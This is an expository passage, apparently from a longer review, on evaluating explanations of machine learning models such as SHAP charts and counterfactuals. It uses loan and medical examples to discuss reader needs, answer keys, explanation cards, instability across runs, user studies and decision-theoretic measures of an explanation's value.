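The loan officer needs reasons to doubt this score, such as a payslip that doesn't match the income on the form, or a circumstance the model has no column for. The correct answer is harder to establish here, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A researcher has to use past loans with known outcomes, or plant errors in the applications.

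The auditor can learn almost nothing from a single refusal. She needs the decisions on thousands of applicants, along with each applicant's sex or ethnicity, which the model may not use as features.

The developer needs to know what happened to the data before it reached the model. Suppose a software update began recording savings in thousands of dollars, so that $8,000 arrived as 8. An explanation that cited low savings would describe the model faithfully and help the developer find the right column. The applicant would wrongly conclude from the same explanation that she had saved too little. SHAP would give all four readers the same values, −0.15 for income and −0.25 for savings, regardless of what each reader could conclude from them.

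How much an error matters also depends on whom it affects. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) models a loan with separate stakes for each party. The bank wants profit, the applicant wants the money but has to repay it, and the regulator wants financial stability and fair access to credit. Suppose the bank earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default. If an explanation leads officers to approve five more good applicants and one more bad one, they make more correct decisions, but the bank is $2,000 worse off. The five good applicants are better off. A study that reported only the officers' accuracy would miss both the bank's loss and the applicants' gain.

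### Finding out what readers need

Many of the entries in such a table would be guesses if it were filled in without consulting users. The easiest way to improve on them is to show people a list of possible questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up a list from the explanation methods then available and used it in interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. Three of its nine categories cover the model's training data, output and performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, what would happen if the input changed, what change would produce a different output, and what changes would leave the output the same.

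They also matched each method with the questions it could answer. They matched feature attributions for a single case, such as SHAP's, only with "why", and counterfactual examples with "why", "why not" and the applicant's question, how to get a different output. The matches are based on earlier literature and a review by four experts, so they can help someone choose an explainer to try but can't show that readers will find their answer in the explanation. A list built from existing methods may also leave out needs that no method meets, which is one reason they added questions from the interviews. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later based both the choice of explainer and its evaluation on users' questions.

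*How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) compared two focus groups, 18 interviews and a survey with 188 usable responses as ways of asking employees of a German IT consulting company what they need explained about its personnel management software. Interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs per participant for the time spent. The survey produced the most needs overall, but with many repeats. People named more needs, and more varied ones, when they spoke freely before seeing a list of categories. These counts don't show which needs matter to a decision.

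Interviews can also show that a reader wants something other than an explanation of the model. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, many of them for military or intelligence use. They turned the answers into a "playbook" of what people in nine roles want. Trainers want cases at the edge of what the system can handle. Buyers want to know what data the model was trained on and whether it suits the data they will use. Lawyers want to know the system's biases and be able to explain it to clients.

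Only three of the 18 people said explicitly that they wanted to know how the AI works. About two-thirds wanted to know about its data or see how it behaved in more situations. Several preferred to change the inputs and watch the result rather than read a prepared explanation, and many took their questions to the engineers or other users. The 18 people were spread over nine roles, so some entries in the playbook may rest on one or two interviews. The roles do not include people affected by a decision.

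For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals, including developers, executives and regulators. One had worked on a credit-scoring model that used unconventional data such as app logins and cash-machine use, and had shown SHAP plots to the bank's business team. The team was used to regression coefficients and couldn't follow the plots. The participant ended up writing a "translation layer" by hand that described each feature's effect as linear, inverse or complex.

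This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show that the team drew correct conclusions from the translation. It's also unclear what the team had to decide. If its job was to approve the model, the general direction of each effect may have been enough. Another participant said that more detail is needed as one traces a decision back through the system. A customer may only need to hear that the balance is too low, while an auditor or developer needs to know how the system works. Time matters too, since financial crime investigators may have targets of one to three days for clearing a case.

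#### From information to action

Asking people what they would do with an explanation gets closer to an interpretive task than asking what they want explained. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, for an average of 72 minutes each, about a scenario from their own profession. The doctors had to choose a drug dose with the help of an AI recommendation, and the teachers had to place students in computer science courses. Each participant looked at a picture of a realistic but non-working interface and described what they would do with it.

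Mansi and colleagues used the transcripts to identify 12 categories of information and 60 actions that people would take with it. Only two of the categories concern how the inputs lead to the model's output or to a different one, which is what SHAP and counterfactual methods describe. The most common category was references to sources the participants already trusted, such as medical literature and teaching standards. Participants also wanted to know how colleagues had responded to the recommendation, which no explainer can extract from the model. One doctor would take a rejection by a pain specialist more seriously than one by a third-year resident.

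The catalog is meant to help developers state which action they expect a piece of information to cause, and then test whether it does. For example, the makers of a system that flags children at risk might expect its score to change which cases welfare workers investigate. The makers might then find that workers use the score mainly to consult a colleague, and so need something they can share.

Most of the actions were mental, such as understanding, comparing or trusting. Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 of these, compared with 270 actions in the outside world and 200 interactions with the system. When asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more." If that counts as an action, almost any explanation is actionable, including one that makes a doctor trust a wrong dose. It is reasonable to test whether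 an explanation changes a user's beliefs, but the test also has to check whether the new beliefs are correct. The participants were also only describing what they would do, and they may act differently on a busy ward.

### What people ask for and what helps them

Sporsem and colleagues followed a team for 18 months as it developed a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians at a Norwegian hospital what explanations they would need to trust the system, but the clinicians couldn't say, even with mock-ups in front of them. The researchers interviewed the developers, sat in on their meetings, and spent 73 hours observing in the clinic, where three clinicians tried the system on nine infants.

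So the developers showed the clinicians predictions without explanations for real infants, always after they had decided on further treatment, and waited for questions. For the first infant, the system predicted a 1% risk, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked anything. It predicted 1% for the second infant too, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

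The developers then watched the clinicians resolve a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until all three recognized the same sign. For the third infant, the developers therefore added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch. The overall predicted risk was 8%, but the graph showed a rise near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when nothing else is wrong.

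The developers had assumed that clinicians would want SHAP, LIME or a similar method. The graph they settled on breaks the model's output into smaller pieces, which the clinicians could compare with their own judgment. It does not show how the model reaches its predictions.

The study is good evidence that observation can uncover a question that interviews miss, but much weaker evidence that the graph improves decisions. The prediction seriously conflicted with the clinicians' judgment only for the eighth infant, whose predicted risk was 76% but whose risk they considered low. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment, on which the infant scored poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but decided to monitor the child more closely. The system may have detected a real problem, or this may have been automation bias.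 Sporsem and colleagues do not report whether the child turned out to have cerebral palsy, so the task has a reader, a question and an action, but no known correct answer. They also warn that clinicians may imagine that the model reasons as clinicians do. Two of the study's four authors were also informants in it, and one may profit if the system reaches the market.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, also combined interviews with observation, following six nursing staff in German home care during their shifts. They argue that practitioners need to know why a recommendation makes sense more than how the algorithm arrived at it. Even if they are right, an explanation written to show why a recommendation makes sense can also make a bad one seem sensible.

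People who can say what they want may still ask for the wrong thing. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which users always say yes to an explanation because they see no harm in having one. Preference studies have a related weakness. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) showed participants two versions of a bank's feedback on each of 32 loan decisions and asked which was more useful to the customer, but the participants were not the customers and never had to act on the feedback. In the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people who judged meals themselves mostly preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Interviews and observation are therefore better for describing the task than for choosing the explainer. Choosing the explainer requires measuring how well people do the task with each one.

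### One person, several tasks

A person's job title doesn't determine their task either. At least 16 of the 18 people in the study by Hoffman and colleagues had experience in more than one role. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of fairness programs in lending, lists four of its 35 participants in two groups, such as regulator and engineer. A loan officer might need reasons to doubt the score when she decides on an application, and later need to know what would raise it when she advises the refused applicant. Hoffman and colleagues also found that people in different roles sometimes need the same explanation.

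It is therefore safer to write one statement per task than one per job, and to tell study participants which task they are doing. Otherwise, an explanation that helped loan officers advise applicants but worsened their lending decisions could appear to have no effect on average.

The qualities that make an explanation good also seem to vary with the task. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate 12 criteria in up to six contexts of use, on a five-point scale of importance. They put similar questions to 32 crowd workers with investment experience. Three of the contexts roughly match the tasks of the loan officer, the auditor and the developer. The experts' average ratings for half of the criteria were:

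| Criterion | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model | Improving a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.14 | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Stability | 3.83 | 3.83 | 4.27 |
| Completeness (covers everything the model uses) | 3.11 | 4.37 | 3.67 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.97 | 3.49 | 3.94 |
| Interactivity (answers follow-up questions) | 4.29 | 3.89 | 3.33 |
| Actionability (helps the reader decide what to do next) | 3.91 | 3.06 | 3.48 |

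Of the 12 criteria, completeness ranked last for supporting a decision and third for auditing. The ratings did not differ significantly between applications such as lending and medical diagnosis, but the survey had only about seven experts per application and could easily have missed a difference. None of the six contexts involved someone challenging a decision about herself. Liao and colleagues caution that the ratings are opinions, which may not match how people behave when they use an explanation.

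They suggest using the ratings as weights. A researcher who can't run a study of the real task would score an explainer on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's importance in the intended context, and add up the results. But in a sum, high scores on some criteria can make up for a low score on another. With the experts' weights for auditing, an explainer with zero for faithfulness and full marks on every other criterion would still get 89% of the maximum score, even though an auditor could not rely on any of its explanations of the model.

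## What a SHAP chart lets a reader conclude, and what readers conclude

Before testing anyone, an evaluator needs an answer key that lists conclusions readers might draw and records whether the explanation supports each one. If the explanation doesn't support a conclusion, the correct answer is "cannot tell", even if the conclusion is true.

### An answer key for the refused loan

The refused applicant's SHAP chart lets a reader conclude that her score of 0.20 is 0.40 below the average for the applicants in the background distribution, and that SHAP attributes 0.25 of that gap to her savings and 0.15 to her income.

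The chart doesn't show whether more savings would have got her the loan. Suppose she has $8,000, applicants are spread evenly over four levels of savings, and savings are unrelated to income. A lenient model and a strict model might give these scores to people with her income:

| Savings | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 (the applicant) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $12,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
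| $16,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| $20,000 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The bottom row is the expected score when only income is known. Suppose the expected score when only savings are known is 0.40 for the lenient model and 0.20 for the strict one, and both models average 0.60 overall. Under the lenient model, learning her savings lowers the expected score by 0.20 if her income is not yet known and by 0.30 if it is. Under the strict model, the drops are 0.40 and 0.10. Both pairs average 0.25, so savings get a SHAP value of −0.25 under both models, and income gets −0.15. The two charts are identical, but the lenient model would approve her with $4,000 more in savings, while the strict model would refuse her at every savings level in the table.

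The key for her chart might begin like this:

| Conclusion | Does the chart support it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| My score is 0.40 below the average | Yes, for this background | |
| My savings lowered my score more than my income did | Yes, by SHAP's method and for this background | |
| With more savings, I would have got the loan | Cannot tell | Running the model on the changed application |
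| Savings matter most for other applicants too | Cannot tell | SHAP values for many applicants |
| An applicant much like me would get much the same chart | Cannot tell | SHAP values for similar applicants |
| Having more savings makes people more likely to repay | Cannot tell | Evidence about what causes repayment |

More information about the model would settle every open question except the last. Savers may tend to repay only because people with steady jobs do both, and the model may have learned that pattern. Savings would then raise or lower scores as the chart shows, but putting money in someone's account would not make them more likely to repay.

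### What an explanation rules out

The lenient and strict models show that one chart can fit models that behave differently. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out how different those models could be for several kinds of explanation. The analysis starts with every model the bank might be using, given what the reader already knows. The applicant's score rules out all models that would have scored her differently. Her chart then rules out any remaining model that would have produced a different chart.

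Now take a random sample of other applicants and consider which combinations of scores the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if, for some samples that could realistically come up, it excludes at least one combination that was possible before. In symbols,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

where $S$ is the sample, $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S$ contains the combinations that were possible once the reader knew the applicant's score, and $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S$ contains those that remain possible after the explanation.

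Whether marginal SHAP values are informative depends on how complicated the model might be. They are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, which could have any depth, but informative if the reader also knows a limit on the tree's depth. Both results assume exact SHAP values and continuous features.

The proof works because her SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with hers, such as her exact income combined with someone else's savings. When features are continuous, other applicants almost never have exactly her income or savings. A sufficiently deep tree can therefore put each of the other applicants in a separate tiny region and give them any scores without changing her chart. A tree with at most $K$ levels of splits has at most $2^K$ regions, so it can do this for only a limited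 number of applicants.

These conditions limit what the result means for a bank. Applicants do share values of features such as the number of dependents, and no real tree has unlimited depth. The proof for trees of limited depth needs a sample with more cases than the tree can have regions, which is over a billion at a depth of 30. The result also doesn't affect the two conclusions marked as supported in the key, because they concern only the applicant's own score and the average. But informativeness is a very weak requirement, since an explanation meets it by excluding a single odd combination of scores.

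Günther and colleagues think that uninformative explanations may be acceptable for exploring data or debugging code, but not where people expect to rely on them, as in legal disputes. They suggest that providers add information about how stable the model or the explanation is.

### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this suggestion into a method. The provider, who can run the model as often as needed, checks which conclusions hold for a particular explanation. A card then presents the explanation with a plain statement of what the reader may and may not conclude from it.

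One example is a loan applicant aged 32 who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her she needs $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes monotonicity, meaning that having more than $14,000 would not count against her. It also assumes stability of the counterfactual, meaning that the bank would still approve her after her age and income had changed. She may also assume stability around the input, meaning that people similar to her would succeed by making the same change.

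Each assumption can be stated as a test of the model. Let $f$ be the score, $t$ the threshold, $x_0$ the applicant and $x_C$ the suggested change to her application:

- Monotonicity in a feature requires $f(x) \ge t$ to remain true however far that feature rises above its value in $x_C$.
- Stability of the counterfactual requires $f(x) \ge t$ for every $x$ in some box around $x_C$, where a box is a range of values for each feature.
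- Stability around the input requires that, for every $x$ in some box around $x_0$, the model refuses $x$ but approves $x + (x_C - x_0)$.

For continuous models, Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, even if it is monotone. Either kind of stability makes it informative. The size of the box still matters, because a guarantee that covers only a $5 change in income would not help anyone plan.

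One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. The advice holds as long as her savings stay above 100 marks and she doesn't open a checking account, a condition that few applicants would guess. The card also warns that a new job or another dependent might change the result. Another card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week, but guarantees the result only if the person's education goes no further than a master's. Someone who assumed that more education couldn't hurt and took a doctorate could lose the favorable prediction.

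These limits were easy to find because they appear directly in a decision tree's branches. A neural network has no branches, so the provider would have to search for the limits another way.

#### A card for SHAP

The SHAP card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For one 43-year-old patient, age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older, or that predicted risk rises with age in general.

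The provider can check the first conclusion by calculating SHAP values for similar patients and drawing a dependence plot, which shows each patient's SHAP value for age against their age. The plot can't confirm the other two conclusions, though it may seem to. In one example, the plot rose with age among the patient's 50 nearest neighbors, but his predicted risk fell when Günther and colleagues raised his age and kept everything else the same. The plot shows only the attribution for age, but changing age can also change the attributions for other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

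The plot matches the predictions exactly only if the model is additive, meaning it adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The card therefore includes two dotted lines that show the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk across the neighborhood when only age changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to judge the effect of age.

A card can also give a tolerance for each feature, which is how far its SHAP value can differ between similar cases. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes the SHAP values informative if the tolerances add up to less than either the model's score or one minus the score. The refused applicant's score is 0.20, so a total below 0.80 is enough, and a tolerance of 0.39 for each of her two features meets that condition. But a very similar applicant's savings could then have a SHAP value anywhere from −0.64 to +0.14,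 so they might count in that applicant's favor. An evaluator therefore needs a stricter limit, chosen to suit the reader's question.

Nobody has yet shown that the cards help readers. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work and concede that the SHAP card is rather technical. Evaluators can already use the cards' checks to work out the correct answers for an answer key.

### When the chart itself changes

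An answer key also requires a chart that stays the same from run to run. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on one refused application, different features took all three top places. They also measured how common such changes are, using four datasets and five types of model. For each case, they compared the explanations from five runs, each with a different background of 100 rows.

The results varied widely between datasets. With one type of neural network, the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs on the German credit data and on a diabetes dataset. The refused application came from the same network and the same German data, so it was an extreme case. But on Give Me Some Credit, a larger dataset about borrowers who fall behind on payments, two runs gave different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons. A method that chooses more representative background rows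 reduced this only to 32.0%.

The attributions usually changed very little, but a small change can swap the ranks of two features with nearly equal attributions. A stability measure based on attribution size can therefore look excellent while the ranking keeps changing. A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation either. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

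Replacing the sampled rows with cluster centers, which summarize groups of similar rows, made the explanations much more repeatable, but the explanations often disagreed with those that used all the training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed by more than a reference level in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly sampled rows. Retraining the model also changed the explanations, and on the smaller datasets it generally mattered more than the choice of background.

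An evaluator should therefore fix the model and background dataset, then run SHAP several times before writing the answer key. If savings ranks first in three runs and income in two, the question "Which feature lowered the score more?" has no stable answer. The evaluator can use a larger background dataset or drop the question, so that participants don't lose marks for disagreeing with one random sample.

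### Data scientists and SHAP charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists avoid these mistakes. They first observed 11 at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as might happen if someone filled in missing values carelessly. This made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38.

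Five participants used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it adds up one curve per feature. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Only four of the 11 questioned the jump at 38, and only one noticed that a category appeared under several names. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran some checks on age and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The chart described the model correctly, but the participant treated it as evidence that the data were sound.

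Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, again with either SHAP or the GAM. About half saw placebo explanations, which were charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. Overall, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness. Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One SHAP user, looking at a genuine chart, suggested that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets.

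People using SHAP read their charts less accurately than people using the GAM, and found the task more demanding. This is consistent with the problem that explanation cards address, since a GAM shows each feature's effect as a single curve. But the two groups also had different models, because running SHAP on the GAM would have taken too much computation, so the result can't show how much of the difference is due to SHAP.

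More experienced participants were less easily misled by the manipulated charts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution. A study of practitioners should therefore recruit people with the same level of experience as the intended readers.

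### Near the decision boundary

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) compared SHAP with LIME in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, a study of 46 people with technical backgrounds. A neural network had sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. Participants in a trial run had relied on what they already believed about features such as crime rates, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

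Participants studied explanations of three low-priced homes, then answered four questions about each of two other low-priced homes. The network was confident about one, while the other was closer to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Correct answers earned two points, wrong answers lost one, and "I do not know" scored zero. The 22 SHAP users averaged 8.18 for the home far from the boundary and 5.55 for the one near it. The 24 LIME users averaged 5.42 and 6.00 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

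Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP is harder to understand near the boundary. That matters for lending because officers are most likely to review borderline applications. However, the study used only one home at each distance from the boundary, so some other difference between the two homes could explain the result. The questions also required participants to apply explanations of three homes to another home that had no explanation. According to the answer key, a SHAP chart doesn't support that step. Participants may have scored lower near the boundary because the explanations applied less well to that home, rather than because they understood the explanations less.

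The software rescaled each chart to fit its largest value, so it drew long bars even when every contribution was small. In the interviews, several SHAP users mistook these long bars for large effects. A study that compares explainers should use the same scale for every chart, or its results may partly reflect how the software scales the bars.

### Conclusions beyond the explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a fictional customer, Alex, who had asked for a higher credit card limit and scored 31. Participants saw three explanations one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how Alex's score would change as each feature varied. For each explanation, they had to say which features mattered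 most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to score 50.

The SHAP chart can answer the first two questions, and all nine participants used it correctly for these. But four also used it to predict what would happen if a feature increased, and three used it to recommend changes. One saw three negative contributions and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them." A negative contribution doesn't show whether a value is too low or too high. The other explanations led to similar mistakes. Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine judged importance from the curves.

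Showing participants all three explanations at once didn't reliably correct these mistakes, even though the explanations together contained every answer. Participants tended to stay with a favorite explanation and treat any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question didn't reliably help either, because it never explained why their earlier reasoning was wrong.

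Xuan and colleagues therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that first points out when the current explanation can't answer a question, and then provides one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP charts. One arm had only the explanation and a short note about it. Another had a chatbot that explained what the chart couldn't show, and a third had the full Navigator. After practicing on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation," which was correct for six of the ten. The SHAP users' accuracy was:

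| Arm | Questions the chart could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chart and explanation of its limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Without help, people gave an unsupported answer to most of the questions that the chart couldn't answer. A test limited to what the chart does show would have missed this. Accuracy on the other questions also rose, so the chatbot users' improvement was not simply a habit of choosing "cannot tell." But they spent five to six minutes longer on the study and took the test immediately after practicing. The study can't show whether they would remember the chart's limits a week later or make better decisions because of them.

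Participants' questions to the chatbot suggest that the problem would arise often in practice. A language model classified 77.5% of them as going beyond the explanation on the screen. With SHAP, the most common of these were about what the applicant could do.

### Writing the questions

Xuan and colleagues recommend including questions that the explanation can't answer. An evaluator can take them directly from the key, but needs a separate key for each explainer. Suppose one group sees the refused applicant's SHAP chart, and another sees the counterfactual explanation "With $4,000 more in savings, the model would have approved the loan." Both groups could get these questions:

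| Question | Correct answer with SHAP | Correct answer with the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| How far was the score below the average? | 0.40 | Cannot tell |
| Which lowered the score more, compared with the average: income or savings? | Savings | Cannot tell |
| Would the model have approved her with $4,000 more in savings? | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Would it have approved her with $10,000 more in savings? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
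| Would it approve a similar applicant who made the same $4,000 change? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Does having more savings make people more likely to repay? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The fourth question tests whether readers assume monotonicity, and the fifth whether they assume stability around the input. If the counterfactual came with a card guaranteeing that any larger amount of savings would also work, the correct answer to the fourth question would be "yes."

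The instructions should tell participants to answer from the explanation alone. Otherwise, a loan officer who knows from experience that the model favors savers may say so, and she would lose marks for an answer that would be right in her job. Renaming the features, as Jalali and colleagues did, keeps participants from using such knowledge, but it also makes the task less like the officer's real work. Asking participants for their reasons is another way to find out whether an answer came from the chart.

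Every question has to include "cannot tell" as an option, because if only some did, its presence would give the answer away. The evaluator should also report the two kinds of question separately, because in the test by Xuan and colleagues, someone who always chose "cannot tell" would have scored 60% overall without reading any charts.

Even a perfect score would not make the explanation useful. An applicant who answered all six questions correctly from the SHAP chart would know that her savings counted most against her, and that she could not use the chart to judge whether saving another $4,000 was worth the effort.

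## Calculating how much an explanation could help

People can read an explanation correctly and still decide no better than before. A user study would reveal this, but only after someone has paid to run it. Decision theory lets an evaluator estimate beforehand how much an explanation could improve decisions. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) set out a method for this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* and argue that anyone who proposes a new explainer should apply it to a specific decision.

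The method starts from a decision task, which is an interpretive task with utilities and probabilities added. The task specifies the actions the reader can take and the possible states of the world, such as the patient having or not having the disease. A utility function, $u(a,s)$, scores each action $a$ in each state $s$. A prior gives the probability of each state before the reader knows anything about the case. The evaluator also needs data on how the state varies with the information the reader will see, such as the patient's features, the model's prediction and the explanation.

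### The best any reader could do

Imagine an ideal reader who knows how likely each state is, given what she sees, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. If she sees information $V$, her average score is the rational-agent benchmark:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

No real reader with the same information can beat this on average. If the ideal reader sees nothing about the individual case, she must choose the same action in every case, and her score is $R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$.

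One of the examples is a doctor deciding whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. Not ordering one scores the same for every patient, because nobody then learns whether the patient was ill. Suppose that score is 0.5 and that 30% of patients have the disease. The ideal doctor orders a biopsy only when the risk is above 0.5, so her score depends on how well the features separate the patients:

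| What the doctor knows | Whom she sends for biopsy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 30% of patients are ill | Nobody | 0.50 |
| Features that split patients into halves with risks of 0.55 and 0.05 | The higher-risk half | 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.525 |
| Features that single out 30% of patients with a risk of 0.9 | Those 30% | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 |
| Exactly who is ill | Everyone who is ill | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 |

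The theoretic value of explanation is the ideal reader's gain from seeing the features, $X$:

$$\Delta_{E} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

The theoretic value is 0.12 if the features single out the high-risk 30%, but only 0.025 if they split the patients into halves. The name is a little misleading, because the formula contains no explanation. The reasoning is that an attribution or a similar explanation can at best help the reader get more out of the features, so the value is the same for SHAP and any rival. Researchers can use it to tell that a task is poorly suited to comparing them, but not to tell which is better.

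In the case with the two halves, no explainer could show much benefit among doctors who already do as well as a rule of never ordering a biopsy. Doctors who did worse would have more to gain. For example, doctors who sent every patient for biopsy would score 0.30, and an explanation could in principle raise that by 0.225. But just telling them to stop ordering biopsies would raise it by 0.20.

The result also depends on the scores. If not ordering a biopsy scored 0.6, even the half with a risk of 0.55 would fall below the break-even point, and the split would be worth nothing. When people disagree about the scores, Hullman and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for different break-even points and reporting the lowest value. The evaluator has to include only plausible break-even points, because the lowest value over the full range is always zero. At a break-even risk of 0 or 1, no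 information can improve the decision.

### What readers already know

Even informative features may tell experienced readers little that they haven't already noticed. The human-complementary value measures what the features add to the readers' own judgments, $H$:

$$\Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_{H \cup X} - R_H$$

Suppose the features identify the 30% of patients at high risk, and doctors working alone already recognize two-thirds of that group, or 20% of all patients, and nobody else. An ideal reader who knew only the doctors' judgments would send that 20% for biopsy and score 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. With the features as well, she would score 0.62. The complementary value is therefore 0.04, a third of the theoretic value.

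Hullman and colleagues calculated both values for estimating home prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. These features reduced the ideal reader's average error by 24.2 percentage points if she otherwise knew only the general distribution of prices, but by 9 points if she also had people's own estimates.

An evaluator can sometimes get the human judgments from existing records. In a chest X-ray version of the medical example, the researchers inferred radiologists' judgments from their written reports and the presence of heart disease from blood tests. A bank could use its officers' past decisions, although it would not know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

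The behavioral value is the only one of the three that requires an experiment with the explanation:

$$\Delta_{\text{behav}} = B - B_{\neg E}$$

Here $B$ is the average score of people who see the explanation, and $B_{\neg E}$ is the average score of people who see everything else, including the model's prediction. The behavioral value can be negative. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends calculating the theoretic and complementary values first and running the experiment only if both are high.

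The benchmark also helps interpret the result. Suppose doctors score 0.57 with the prediction alone and 0.59 with the explanation too. The most they could have gained was 0.05, the distance from 0.57 to 0.62, so the gain of 0.02, though small, is two-fifths of the possible improvement.

### Why an ideal reader needs no explanation

An explanation computed from the features and the prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reader who has both. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $Z$ for the explanation,

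$$R_{X \cup \hat Y \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat Y}$$

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone could produce one piece of information from another without knowing the true state, the new piece cannot lead to better decisions than the original. An ideal doctor with the patient's features and the prediction could work out the SHAP chart herself, so seeing it would not change her estimate of the risk. A doctor who is also given the chart can ignore it. Each set of information is therefore at least as good as the other, so the scores must be equal. SHAP usually samples its background rows at random, but this does not change the result because the sampling does not depend on whether the patient is ill.

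By the same argument, the model's prediction doesn't help the ideal reader either, because the model computes it from the features. She already knows everything about the link between features and disease that any model could learn.

Hullman and colleagues describe two ways an explanation might help real readers. Some readers can't take in all the features accurately, and a short list of the important ones may be easier to use. Others know the probabilities but choose carelessly or under time pressure. An explanation may help them judge whether a prediction is right, for example by showing whether it rests on features they would expect to matter. This check works only if wrong predictions tend to come with less plausible explanations, and Jin and colleagues worry that explainers won't meet this condition. Readers who know nothing about the subject can't make the check. They need information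 that bears directly on the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

#### An applicant who does not know the model

The proof assumes that the ideal reader already knows how the model behaves, but the refused loan applicant doesn't. She needs to find out what the model would do if she changed her application.

The lenient and strict models give her the same score and the same SHAP chart, but only the lenient one would approve her if she had $4,000 more in savings. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely to be the bank's model. Saving the money and reapplying scores 1 if the bank approves her and 0 if it doesn't. Borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate scores 0.6.

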